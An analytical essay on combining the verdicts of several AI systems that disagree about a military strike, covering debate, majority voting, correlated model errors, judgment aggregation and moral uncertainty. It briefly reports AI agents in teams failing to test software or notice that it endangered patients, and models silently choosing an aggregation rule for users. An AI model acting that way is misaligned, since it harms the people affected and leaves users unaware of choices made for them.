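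Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it endangered patients, and to try to fix it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the difference in the sepsis task, but for less of it in a second task, recommending news articles. All the models came from Anthropic.

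The experiment doesn't show how to tell which of two systems is right, because its agents weren't giving opposite verdicts on a case. But a conflict between A and B could easily go unexamined for the same reason. If an analyst, a planner and the officer all see the conflict on a shared screen, each may assume that somebody else is checking the footage. One of them should have the explicit job of checking it, and the authority to delay the decision until that's done.

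### Does a procedure find the truth or only produce agreement?

Testers can measure how often a debate or an arbiter picks the right answer by replaying past conflicts. They might take 200 cases in which A and B disagreed and the correct answer later became known, run the procedure on each, and count the correct results. If 140 are correct, the officer can treat the winner of a similar dispute as about 70% likely to be right. If only 100 are correct, the procedure is no better than flipping a coin.

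A debate that is no better than a coin toss can still do harm, because it replaces a visible disagreement with an agreement that looks like strong evidence. Two independent systems that are each 90% accurate are right about 99% of the time when they agree from the start, if both answers were equally likely beforehand. When they agree only because one gave way, and either was equally likely to do so, they are right half the time. The officer therefore needs to see the verdicts from before the debate as well as the final one.

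Nobody can run this test on contested moral verdicts, because there are no agreed answers to score them against. A debate about whether an attack is permissible may still uncover a factual mistake that the officer can check on the map, such as a school that one system overlooked. If A and B come to agree without uncovering anything that can be checked, the officer learns only which system changes its answer more easily.

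## Does asking more systems and taking a majority settle it?

If systems A and B disagree, the officer can ask a third system, C, to judge the vehicle without seeing their verdicts, and then follow the majority. Unlike a debate, this keeps the systems from influencing one another. The idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If the members of a group are each right more than half the time and err independently, a majority vote is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

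Suppose A, B and C are each right 90% of the time and err independently. All three are right in 72.9% of cases and exactly two are right in 24.3%, so the majority is right in 97.2%. With five such systems, the majority is right in 99.1%. Even if each system is right only 60% of the time, the majority among 101 independent systems is right about 98% of the time.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) states that the original theorem requires voters to be equally accurate, better than chance and independent, and to choose between exactly two options. Later versions drop the need for equal accuracy, but being better than chance is still essential. If each voter were right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 would be right only about 2% of the time. Systems that are accurate overall can still be worse than chance on unusual cases. If systems with 90% overall accuracy are usually wrong about vehicles under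 camouflage nets, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate on those vehicles.

The theorem also assumes there is a correct answer. If three of five suppliers trained their systems to minimize total deaths, those three systems may outvote the other two on whether an attack is permissible, but the result only reflects how many suppliers chose that principle.

### What a majority is worth once the votes are in

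The 97.2% applies only before anyone has seen the votes, because it includes cases where the panel is unanimous. An officer who already knows that A and B disagree can't get a unanimous panel.

Suppose two systems classify the vehicle as military and one as civilian. If the vehicle is military, the chance of a 2–1 vote for "military" is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. If it is civilian, the chance is 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.027. The vote is nine times as likely if the vehicle is military, so if both classifications were equally likely beforehand, the majority is right 90% of the time. C alone would have given the same answer with the same reliability, because A and B are equally reliable and disagree, so their verdicts cancel out. The majority's overall accuracy of 97.2% is an average over unanimous votes, which are right 99.9% of the time, and split votes, which are right 90% of the time.

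The same reasoning works for a panel of any size. Each vote for "military" multiplies the odds that the vehicle is military by p ÷ (1 − p), and each vote for "civilian" divides them by the same number. Opposite votes cancel in pairs, which leaves

odds after the vote = odds before × (p ÷ (1 − p))^margin

where the margin is the number of votes for "military" minus the number for "civilian". The size of the panel doesn't appear in the formula. With an even prior, the majority is right this often:

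| Margin | Examples | Each system 90% accurate | Each system 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–0, 2–1, 5–4 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 2–0, 8–6 | 98.8% | 84.5% |
| 3 | 3–0, 6–3 | 99.9% | 92.7% |

A 5–4 vote among nine systems is therefore no stronger evidence than one system's opinion. The prior still matters. On the road where one vehicle in ten is military, a 2–1 vote for "military" from systems that are 90% accurate raises the probability that the vehicle is military to only 50%. The formula assumes that the systems err independently and are equally accurate on both kinds of vehicle.

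### Larger panels are right more often and split more often

In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out that adding independent advisers makes the majority more reliable but disagreement more common. They call a panel split when at least two advisers are on each side, since a lone dissenter may just be one adviser's mistake. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in over 99.999% of cases, but the panel is split in about 61% of cases.

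As the panel grows, the chance of a correct majority and the chance of a split both approach 100%. If each adviser is at least 80% accurate, a correct majority is more likely than a split however large the panel is. Below 80%, a split eventually becomes more likely, at 14 advisers if each is right 70% of the time and at 6 if each is right 60% of the time. The threshold is 80% because of how the chances change in a large panel. If each adviser is right with probability p, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)). These factors are equal when p is 0.8.

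A designer can use the 80% boundary to predict whether users of a large panel will see splits more often than the panel gives correct answers. It isn't a threshold for trusting the majority, because a panel can be both split and right. For a decision about one particular vehicle, the margin of the vote is more useful. A panel of 14 advisers who are each 70% accurate has a correct majority 93.8% of the time, but after an 8–6 vote the majority is right only 84.5% of the time, so an officer is right to trust the majority less after a narrow vote.

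Some dissent is normal even in an ideal panel. If each of 20 systems is right 90% of the time, on average two of them will be wrong about a given vehicle. If a panel splits less often than expected, even after allowing for easy cases and unequal accuracy, Sasahara and colleagues suggest treating this as evidence that its members' errors are linked.

### Why separately built systems fail together

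Engineers dealt with this problem long before language models. In multiversion programming, separate teams write programs for the same task so that the correct versions can outvote a faulty one. This works best if the programs fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), which became a standard reference on how separately written programs can fail together.

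Systems can fail together without sharing any code or data, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose 80% of vehicles are easy and each system is right about 98% of those, while the other 20% are hard and each system is right about 58% of those. Each system is then right about 90% of all vehicles. Even if their errors are independent within each group, a majority of three is right only 92.3% of the time. Most disagreements between A and B are about hard vehicles, so C is right in only 68% of them, despite its 90% accuracy overall.

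Language models often make the same mistakes, and not only because they find the same cases hard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A buyer who picks leading products from three suppliers may therefore get systems that are much less independent than they appear.

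Systems can also err in the same direction. The three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* all overestimated, on average, how likely events were to happen. Averaging their forecasts would leave that bias in place.

### Nine judges with about two votes

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows why adding systems stops helping. If N systems are each right with probability p and their errors have an average correlation of r, the share of correct votes varies from case to case with a variance of

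p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r) ÷ N

As N grows, the variance shrinks toward zero if r is 0, but never falls below p(1 − p)r if r is positive. N correlated votes are as variable as N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. This is the general form of the formula for three debating models. The number of effective votes stays below 1 ÷ r however large the panel is.

Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had judged each pair in the same way, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

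The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine-model panel had 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

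The votes were still informative. When the nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. But nine models this accurate would almost never be unanimously wrong if their errors were independent, and about one in eleven of these models' unanimous verdicts was wrong.

Rewording the prompt and reversing the order of the labels barely changed the number of effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the number to 1.94, because their errors became more alike. Using only the best model from each developer reduced it to 1.93, and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different developers. Five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average, so the last four added only about 0.2.

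Some of these shared errors may not be real, because many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous. If all nine models reasonably read a pair differently from most people, Kohli counts nine mistakes. But the panel also had only 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench, where models choose the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance. Ambiguity is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

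### When a vote beats its best member

Kohli repeated the comparison on other tests, and Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, made a similar one with 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions:

| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs (first set) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (second set) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
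| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

In the law test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with 15 models and four options, some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Manrique and colleagues blame the vote's poor result on correlated errors. Unequal accuracy must have contributed too, since the models' scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and every vote counted the same.

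The best model is also easier to identify after the test than before it. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them. A court that didn't know which model knew Colombian law best would have done better to follow the majority than to pick a model at random. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, examined all 4,060 trios of 30 models on a general knowledge test. The majority beat the trio's best member in only 10% of trios. When Kim chose the best member using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the majority won in 19%.

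Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports much better results for voting. On 30 competition mathematics problems, Liu took one answer from each of four models by different developers, and the most common answer was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for the most common of 32 answers from one of those models.

The results differ partly because the studies compared panels with different baselines. Liu mainly used repeated answers from one model, which tend to repeat that model's mistakes, while Kohli, like Manrique and colleagues, used the panel's best member. Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal.

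The benefit of a panel also depends on the type of question. Liu's models often failed on the same problems. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.47, higher than in Kohli's first test. But a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so wrong votes can be split. If two models correctly answer 204 while the other two answer 117 and 350, the correct answer wins with only half the votes. When Liu used the panel to choose among twelve answers from one model, the gain over that model's most common answer was 20 percentage points on these 30 problems, but less than 3 points on two multiple-choice tests.

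On a yes-or-no question, any two systems that are wrong must give the same wrong answer. Liu's formula gives the chance that a whole panel agrees on one wrong answer. It multiplies the chance that all M members are wrong by s^M, where s is the chance that a mistaken model picks the most tempting wrong answer. Suppose there are 5% of questions on which all four models in a panel are wrong. If s is 0.3, the models agree on the same wrong answer on about 0.04% of all questions. If the questions are yes-or-no, s is 1, so they agree on the wrong answer on the full 5%.

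The officer could therefore ask the systems to identify the vehicle before asking whether it is military. If A and C both name the same model of rocket launcher, this is better evidence than both answering "military", provided that mistaken systems would usually name different vehicles. Open questions can be harder, though. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that when models had to write their own answers to graduate-level science questions instead of choosing from a list, they all failed together on 12.7% of the questions.

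### Giving better systems more weight

If systems differ in accuracy, giving them equal votes wastes information. When their errors are independent, the best weight for each vote is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability that the system is right. A system that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by 9, and one that is right 70% of the time multiplies them by 2.33. Two of the weaker systems together multiply the odds by 5.4, so they should lose to the stronger one, but three multiply them by 12.7 and should win.

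In *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025) propose ranking vehicles by how well they can see. In their example, five vehicles at a junction share their answers on whether a pedestrian is on the crossing. Two report that it is clear, but one's camera covers only 22% of the crossing, and the pedestrian doesn't appear in the other's image. Under the "two-expert" rule, a vehicle changes its answer if two better-placed vehicles contradict it, so both of these vehicles correct their mistake.

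They then simulated groups of 20 vehicles. In one experiment, 52.7% of the vehicles' initial beliefs were wrong. The two-expert rule corrected almost all of the errors and introduced few, while majority voting introduced about six times as many as it corrected. The jury theorem predicts that majority voting will make things worse when voters are wrong more than half the time. In a group where every vehicle was fairly accurate, with error rates of up to 22%, majority voting did better than the two-expert rule. The simulation assumed that vehicles with better views make fewer errors, so it couldn't test whether the ranking identifies the right experts.

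Neither kind of weighting helps much with the officer's original problem. A and B are equally reliable, so their votes get equal weights and still cancel. If they are also the two top-ranked experts, the two-expert rule can't change either one's verdict, so they still disagree. Weighting can't correct shared errors either. When Kohli weighted the nine judges by their accuracy, the result on the first test rose only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

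### When everyone agrees

A unanimous panel can be less convincing than it looks if something could have affected all its members at once. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a model of a police identity parade. Normally, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But in 1% of parades something is wrong, such as the suspect being the only person who fits the description, and each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

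If the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent beforehand, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94%, but ten raise it to only about 58%. Each witness misses a guilty suspect almost half the time, so ten would rarely all agree in a fair parade, and their agreement suggests the parade was biased. Gunn and colleagues relate this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a defendant in a capital case went free if all the judges found the defendant guilty.

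A corrupted video feed or a misleading marking on a vehicle could affect AI systems in the same way. Suppose systems that are each 90% accurate err independently, except that in 1% of cases a shared fault makes all of them answer "military". If both answers are equally likely beforehand, three unanimous verdicts of "military" are 98.5% likely to be right, compared with 99.9% without the shared fault. A fourth matching verdict doesn't increase that probability, and with 20 it falls to about 93%. In this model, an 8–1 vote for "military" is better evidence than a 9–0 vote, because the one dissent rules out the fault.

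Real faults rarely affect every system so completely, and in Kohli's test unanimous verdicts were much more accurate than split ones, so an officer shouldn't distrust a panel merely because it agrees. But once a few systems agree, checking for a shared fault is more useful than asking another system that uses the same feed. For example, the officer can test the panel on a known civilian vehicle in that feed.

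### Choosing a useful third system

When A and B disagree, their votes cancel, so a majority of three always follows C. How often C is right in those cases therefore matters more than its overall accuracy.

Suppose A and B are each 90% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, so they are both right about 84.6% of vehicles and conflict over 10.8%. The officer can choose between two candidates for the third system:

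| Candidate | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when A and B conflict | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92% | 60% | 91.1% |
| Second | 88% | 80% | 93.2% |

The second candidate makes more mistakes, but many of them are about vehicles that A and B both classify correctly, so A and B outvote it.

Research on combining models supports choosing this way. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) describes a method that builds panels one model at a time, taking into account how much each candidate adds to the information the chosen models already provide about the correct answer. On tests of medicine, general knowledge and film reviews, these panels consistently beat panels of the same size built by other strong methods. Kim found that, after adjusting for accuracy, trios of models that shared more errors gained less from voting.

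Choosing the system that disagrees most with A and B would be a mistake, because a system can disagree often just by making more errors. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, found that the plain correlation between two models' correct answers barely predicted how much they would gain from being combined, while a version adjusted for accuracy predicted it much better.

Comparing systems two at a time can also mislead. Suppose three systems are each wrong about 100 of 1,000 vehicles, and every pair shares 10 errors. If all three are wrong about the same 10 vehicles, the majority is wrong about only those 10, but the votes are unanimous, so nobody gets a warning. If each pair shares a different 10, the majority is wrong about 30 vehicles, and every one of those votes is split. The correlations between pairs are the same in both cases. Chen proves that such correlations can't show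 how often all members fail together, a rate that limits what any vote can achieve. On 330 mathematics problems, 67 models all failed on 5.2%, more than twice the rate that their pairwise correlations predicted.

Testers should therefore try each candidate on past conflicts between A and B, as they would an arbiter. If there are many candidates, the winner may have won by luck, so testers should check it on a separate set of conflicts.

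To get the majority verdict, the officer needs to consult C only when A and B conflict. Liu tried a similar scheme on 500 mathematics problems, asking two models first and the other two only if the first two disagreed. This was as accurate as asking all four every time, and it took an average of 2.2 answers per problem. C can still be useful when A and B agree. It can't outvote them, but if it is often right where both are wrong, its disagreement gives the officer a reason to look at the footage again before firing.

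## How can verdicts that rest on different values be combined?

A decision to attack usually depends on several questions, some about facts and some about values. Suppose a strike is acceptable only if the target is military and the expected harm to civilians is proportionate, meaning not excessive for the military gain. Three systems assess a planned strike:

| | Is the target military? | Is the harm proportionate? | Should the strike go ahead? |
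|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System B | Yes | No | No |
| System C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each system's answers are consistent. But the majority answers are that the target is military, the harm is proportionate, and the strike should not go ahead. Together, these answers contradict the rule all three systems applied.

The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) showed how general it is. In one example, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the purchase, yet every condition has a 2–1 majority. If approving a strike required a third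 condition, such as the lack of a less harmful alternative, three systems could unanimously reject the strike while a majority affirmed each condition.

Replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining judgments on connected questions can meet all of these requirements:

- It works for any combination of judgments, provided each member is consistent.
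- It gives every member the same influence.
- It treats every question in the same way, so the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question.
- Its results are always complete and consistent, and include whatever follows from them.

A group therefore has to give up at least one. It could let a single system decide, which is always consistent but ignores the others' judgments. It could also hope that its members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every question, all the yeses are on one side and all the noes on the other. Majority voting then reproduces the judgments of the member in the middle. No ordering of A, B and C has this property, and nobody can guarantee in advance that a group will have such an ordering.

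Or the group could accept that some questions will stay open. With three connected questions, it can endorse only answers that more than two-thirds of the members support. If it endorses an answer to all three, fewer than a third of the members reject each answer, so at least one member must accept all of them. Since that member's answers are consistent, the group's are too. In a panel of three, however, "more than two-thirds" means all three members, and A, B and C do not all agree on any question.

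### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

The usual solution is to stop treating every question in the same way. In premise-based voting, the systems vote on each condition, and the decision follows from the results. In conclusion-based voting, they vote only on the strike itself. In the example, the strike is approved under premise-based voting and rejected under conclusion-based voting, so anyone who picks the procedure after seeing the verdicts also picks the outcome.

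When a strike has to meet every condition, conclusion-based voting is never more permissive than premise-based voting. Any system that votes for the strike must have accepted every condition, so a majority for the strike guarantees a majority for each condition, but every condition can have majority support without a majority for the strike.

Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, compared how often the two procedures get the right answer. Applying their formulas to three systems that are each right about each condition 90% of the time, with independent errors and conditions that each hold half the time, gives:

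| | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions overall | 97.2% | 96.5% |
| Strikes approved when both conditions hold | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Strikes approved when only one condition holds | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Bovens and Rabinowicz found that premise-based voting is always better at reaching the right answer for the right reasons. Conclusion-based voting can be right more often overall when the voters are few and not very accurate and the conditions for approval are rarely all met. If each of the three systems were right only 60% of the time on each condition, conclusion-based voting would decide correctly 73% of the time and premise-based voting 71%. But conclusion-based voting would approve only 30% of the strikes that met both conditions, compared with 42% for premise-based voting. Its higher overall accuracy here comes mainly from rejecting more strikes, sometimes for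 the wrong reason.

The officer can't judge from these averages how far to trust a particular result. If each system is 90% accurate and each condition is initially as likely to hold as not, a condition upheld by a 2–1 vote is 90% likely to hold. When both conditions are upheld by 2–1 votes, the chance that both hold is only 81%. Premise-based voting would therefore approve the strike in the example, even though about one in five such strikes would fail at least one condition.

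All of this assumes that both questions have a correct answer. Whether the target is military has one, but whether the harm is excessive may not, because that depends partly on how much a civilian life should count against a military gain. The premise-based approach has an advantage here that doesn't depend on voting, which is that it keeps the two questions separate. The officer can settle the first from the systems' records and, for the second, apply a standard of proportionality that somebody responsible has chosen, as the hospital did with its principle for allocating beds.

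List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* describes an argument for voting on conclusions alone. Legislators might unanimously want to protect a natural habitat, some for its beauty, some for religious reasons and some for the tourists it attracts. A vote on any one of these reasons would fail, and insisting on an official reason would divide people who agree on what to do. The opposing view is that a public decision needs public reasons, so that others can challenge them. That view seems better for a military strike, because an investigator who finds dead civilians will want to know which claim was wrong.

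However, people may disagree about which claims are the premises. One analyst may conclude that a strike is acceptable because the harm is proportionate. Another may be so sure the strike is wrong that they conclude the harm must be excessive. List and Pettit point out that the claims don't determine which way to reason.

Computer scientists have worked on a related problem called belief merging, usually assuming that the sources are equally reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a method for finding the consistent set of answers closest to the sources' answers, with one point of distance for every answer that differs. In the strike example, A's, B's and C's answers are each a total of 4 points away from the three systems' answers. Answering no to everything is 5 points away. The method ends in a three-way tie between the original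 positions.

### Acting without knowing which moral view is right

Suppose the systems agree on every fact and differ only in their principles. An officer who can't tell which principle is right faces what philosophers call moral uncertainty. Most proposals for dealing with it use more than a yes or no from each view, because the same view may imply a small moral difference between two options and a large one between two others.

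Suppose the vehicle is driving through a village, and each system scores three options from 0 to 10:

| | System A | System B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Let the vehicle go | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Follow it and strike outside the village | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The simplest proposal is to act on whichever view one finds most credible. *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) defends it. The proposal gives no answer if the officer finds both principles equally credible. If the officer leans 51% to 49% toward B's, it recommends striking now, although both systems consider following the vehicle nearly as good as their preferred option. The result also depends on how one counts views. If the officer has 55% confidence in A's principle and 45% in B's, the officer acts on A's. But if A's comes in two versions, with 30% and 25%, B's becomes the single most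 credible view.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), defend maximizing expected choiceworthiness where the views allow it. The choiceworthiness of an option is how strongly a moral view favors it. The officer multiplies each view's score by the officer's credence in that view (how likely the officer thinks it is to be correct) and adds up the results:

expected choiceworthiness = credence in A's view × A's score + credence in B's view × B's score

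With equal credences, this is the average in the table, and following the vehicle has the highest score, 8. The credences describe how plausible the officer finds each principle, not how accurate the systems are.

Newberry and Ord proposed a different procedure in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). The officer imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to the officer's credence in it. The delegates negotiate before they vote, and may give way on a question they consider minor in return for support on one they consider vital. If A and B have equal numbers of delegates, neither side can win alone, and the obvious deal is to follow the vehicle.

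Bargaining theory offers a more exact version of such a deal, which is to pick the option with the largest Nash product. An option's Nash product is found by measuring how much each view gains from it compared with having no agreement, then multiplying those gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examined this idea in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

### Comparing the scales

The average of 8 depends on treating a point from A as equal to a point from B. If we multiply all of B's scores by ten, B still ranks the options in the same order, with the same relative distances between them. But the averages become 50 for striking now, 5 for letting the vehicle go and 44 for following it, so B's favorite wins. B's favorite wins with any factor above four, and A's favorite wins if we shrink B's scores to less than a quarter of their size.

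Two moral views have no common unit that would show which scale is right. A view on which everything is enormously important can therefore dominate the decision, even if the officer finds that view very implausible. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

One remedy is to rescale the scores so that each system's worst option gets 0 and its best gets 10, but the result then depends on which options are on the list. The scores in the example already fit this scale. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, shelling the entire village. A gives it −90, and B gives it 0, the same as letting the vehicle go. After rescaling, A's scores for the original three options are 9, 10 and 9.8, because the differences between them are small compared with the gap between them and shelling the village. B's scores stay the same. Striking now averages 9.5 and following the vehicle 8.9, so an option that nobody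 would choose has changed the decision. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to equalize the variance of the scores when scales aren't comparable. Applied to just these four options, their method also favors striking now.

The Nash product avoids this difficulty. If a score of 0 stands for having no agreement, the products are 0, 0 and 64, and multiplying B's scores by ten turns 64 into 640 without changing which option wins. But the result depends on what would happen without an agreement. In the officer's case, nobody fires unless someone decides to, so the vehicle gets away. Compared with that outcome, A's score falls by 10 points if the officer strikes now and by 2 if the officer follows the vehicle. No option raises A's score, so A has no reason to bargain, and its view in effect has a veto. If the default were to fire, B's view would have the veto.

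### Which compromises people and models choose

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people prefer the sum or the Nash product. They asked Americans to choose the best compromise among three health proposals that affected three equally large groups. In one scenario, one proposal would save two groups $101 per medical visit and the third group $1, while another would save every group $51. The first proposal has the larger sum (203 versus 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 versus 10,201).

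When the product and sum rules disagreed and participants saw charts of the proposals, 67–76% of responses matched the product and 11–18% matched the sum. Without charts, the figures were 54% and 17%. Participants also preferred the product to a rule that maximizes the benefit of the worst-off group.

Many participants seem to have struggled with the bare numbers. In control scenarios, where both rules favored the same proposal, only 42% of those without charts chose it, compared with 64–76% of those with charts. The word "compromise" may also have made people more likely to choose balanced proposals. Sharing benefits among groups also differs from being unsure which moral view is correct, because a group that gets $1 has a complaint against the others, and it isn't clear that a moral view can have one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to divide benefits fairly than about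 how the officer should act.

Current AI systems don't agree on a compromise either. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two users' ratings of five options and authorized the models to choose a reasonable way to combine the ratings. In one case, the users rated one option 1 and 9, and both rated another option 4. GPT and Qwen chose the first, which has the higher total, while Claude chose the second, which leaves the less satisfied user better off.

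Across 600 such conflicts with invented ratings, GPT chose the option with the higher total 79% of the time, Qwen 81% and Claude 53%. With real film ratings, the figures were 58%, 86% and 41%. All three models applied both rules perfectly when told which one to use, so inability to calculate doesn't explain the differences. Repeating an identical request also changed the selected option in 8–20% of cases, depending on the model. If the officer asks a third system to find a fair compromise between A and B, the answer may therefore depend on which system is asked.

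### Merging several models' moral scores

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to merge moral verdicts statistically in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*. Language models read summaries of 42,501 dilemmas from Reddit and scored how acceptable the behavior was, from 0 to 1, under each of five moral approaches, including duty-based ethics and utilitarianism.

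They then used expectation-maximization, a method for estimating something that nobody can observe directly. They assumed that each dilemma has a hidden label, acceptable or unacceptable, and that each model has a typical range of scores for either label. The calculation starts with a guess at those ranges and alternates between two steps:

1. Use the ranges to calculate how probable it is that each dilemma is acceptable.
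2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate each model's ranges.

It stops when the numbers barely change. Models whose scores clearly separate the two groups end up with more influence.

This method has an advantage over plain averaging, which can give extreme scores too much influence. When Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random, the average ended up closer to the fake model's scores than to any real model's. The new method gave the fake model little influence.

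But the hidden label comes entirely from the models' own scores, so it isn't moral truth, and Yuan and colleagues say they aim for coherence rather than correctness. A model counts as reliable if it fits the pattern in the group's scores. If most of a panel had learned its morals from defenders of slavery, this method would give a lone abolitionist model little influence. With only A and B, there is no wider group to compare them with, and the method would tend to favor whichever system divides cases more sharply into good and bad, which is a matter of style as much as judgment.

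Yuan and colleagues also retrained part of an outlying model, Llama2-13B, to bring it closer to the consensus. Its agreement with the consensus on duty-based ethics rose from 38 to 59 out of 100. In a group of four Llama models that agreed only weakly with one another, the same retraining slightly reduced the outlier's agreement. Yuan and colleagues see this as a strength, because their method doesn't create a consensus where none exists. Whether moving a model toward the consensus improves it depends on whether the consensus is right, and there is no ground truth to check that against. The models were small or are now old, but newer ones would face the same difficulty.

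Systems can also merge their views in words instead of numbers. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) warns that people may accept a consensus statement written by a language model only because it is vague enough to hide their disagreement, and that nobody can inspect how the model weighed their opinions. A and B could both endorse "force is acceptable when the circumstances justify it" and still disagree about this vehicle.

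Discussion can also lose facts. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) had groups of models discuss uncontroversial moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. The groups got 19.2% of them wrong, which the paper attributes to relevant facts being lost during discussion.

### What a merged score hides

In the table of three options, striking now has an average score of 5. An option that both systems scored 5 would have the same average, so the average doesn't show A's severe objection to striking now.

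Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that AI developers routinely lose valuable disagreement through perspectival homogenization, the unjustified suppression of relevant differences of opinion in some part of a system's development. When several people label posts as hateful or harmless, for example, a majority vote can erase the answers of the few who know enough about a form of abuse to recognize it. Similarly, an evaluator who knows of other data that an attacker could combine with the system's output may see a privacy risk that the others miss, but a majority vote would treat her finding as an outlier.

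Fazelpour and Fleisher write about people who disagree while building a single system, but their argument also applies to an officer who sees only the average of A's and B's scores. They also reject the common assumption that disagreement matters only in subjective tasks. The privacy risk, for example, is real whether or not anyone else notices it. A's objection to striking now could likewise come from its values or from a school that B overlooked, and an officer who sees only the average has no reason to find out which.

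Someone still has to decide, and a panel that keeps exploring its differences may run out of time. Fazelpour and Fleisher accept that disagreement causes friction and delay, and that not every minority opinion is worth keeping. They recommend asking for the reasons behind each judgment, which makes a weak objection easier to dismiss.

I think the reply justifies choosing one option, but not discarding the disagreement before the choice. The officer can keep the separate scores and reasons until the last moment, then apply a rule to them and record which system objected and why. This takes little extra time, and people can learn from the record if the strike goes wrong.

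### Who may choose the rule and the weights

Somebody has to decide how much each view counts, and often nobody notices who made that decision. A supplier can multiply its influence on an average by ten by making its system score options from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10. A model that merges the scores also makes a choice, and its output usually doesn't mention it. When Du's requests didn't specify who should choose the rule, the models recommended a single option in 93–98% of the conflicts.

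When users said that they wanted to decide how to trade off their preferences, the models picked an option for them in only one of 3,600 responses. In nearly all the others, the models explained which option each way of trading them off would favor and asked which to use. Officers who want to make this trade-off themselves should therefore say so.

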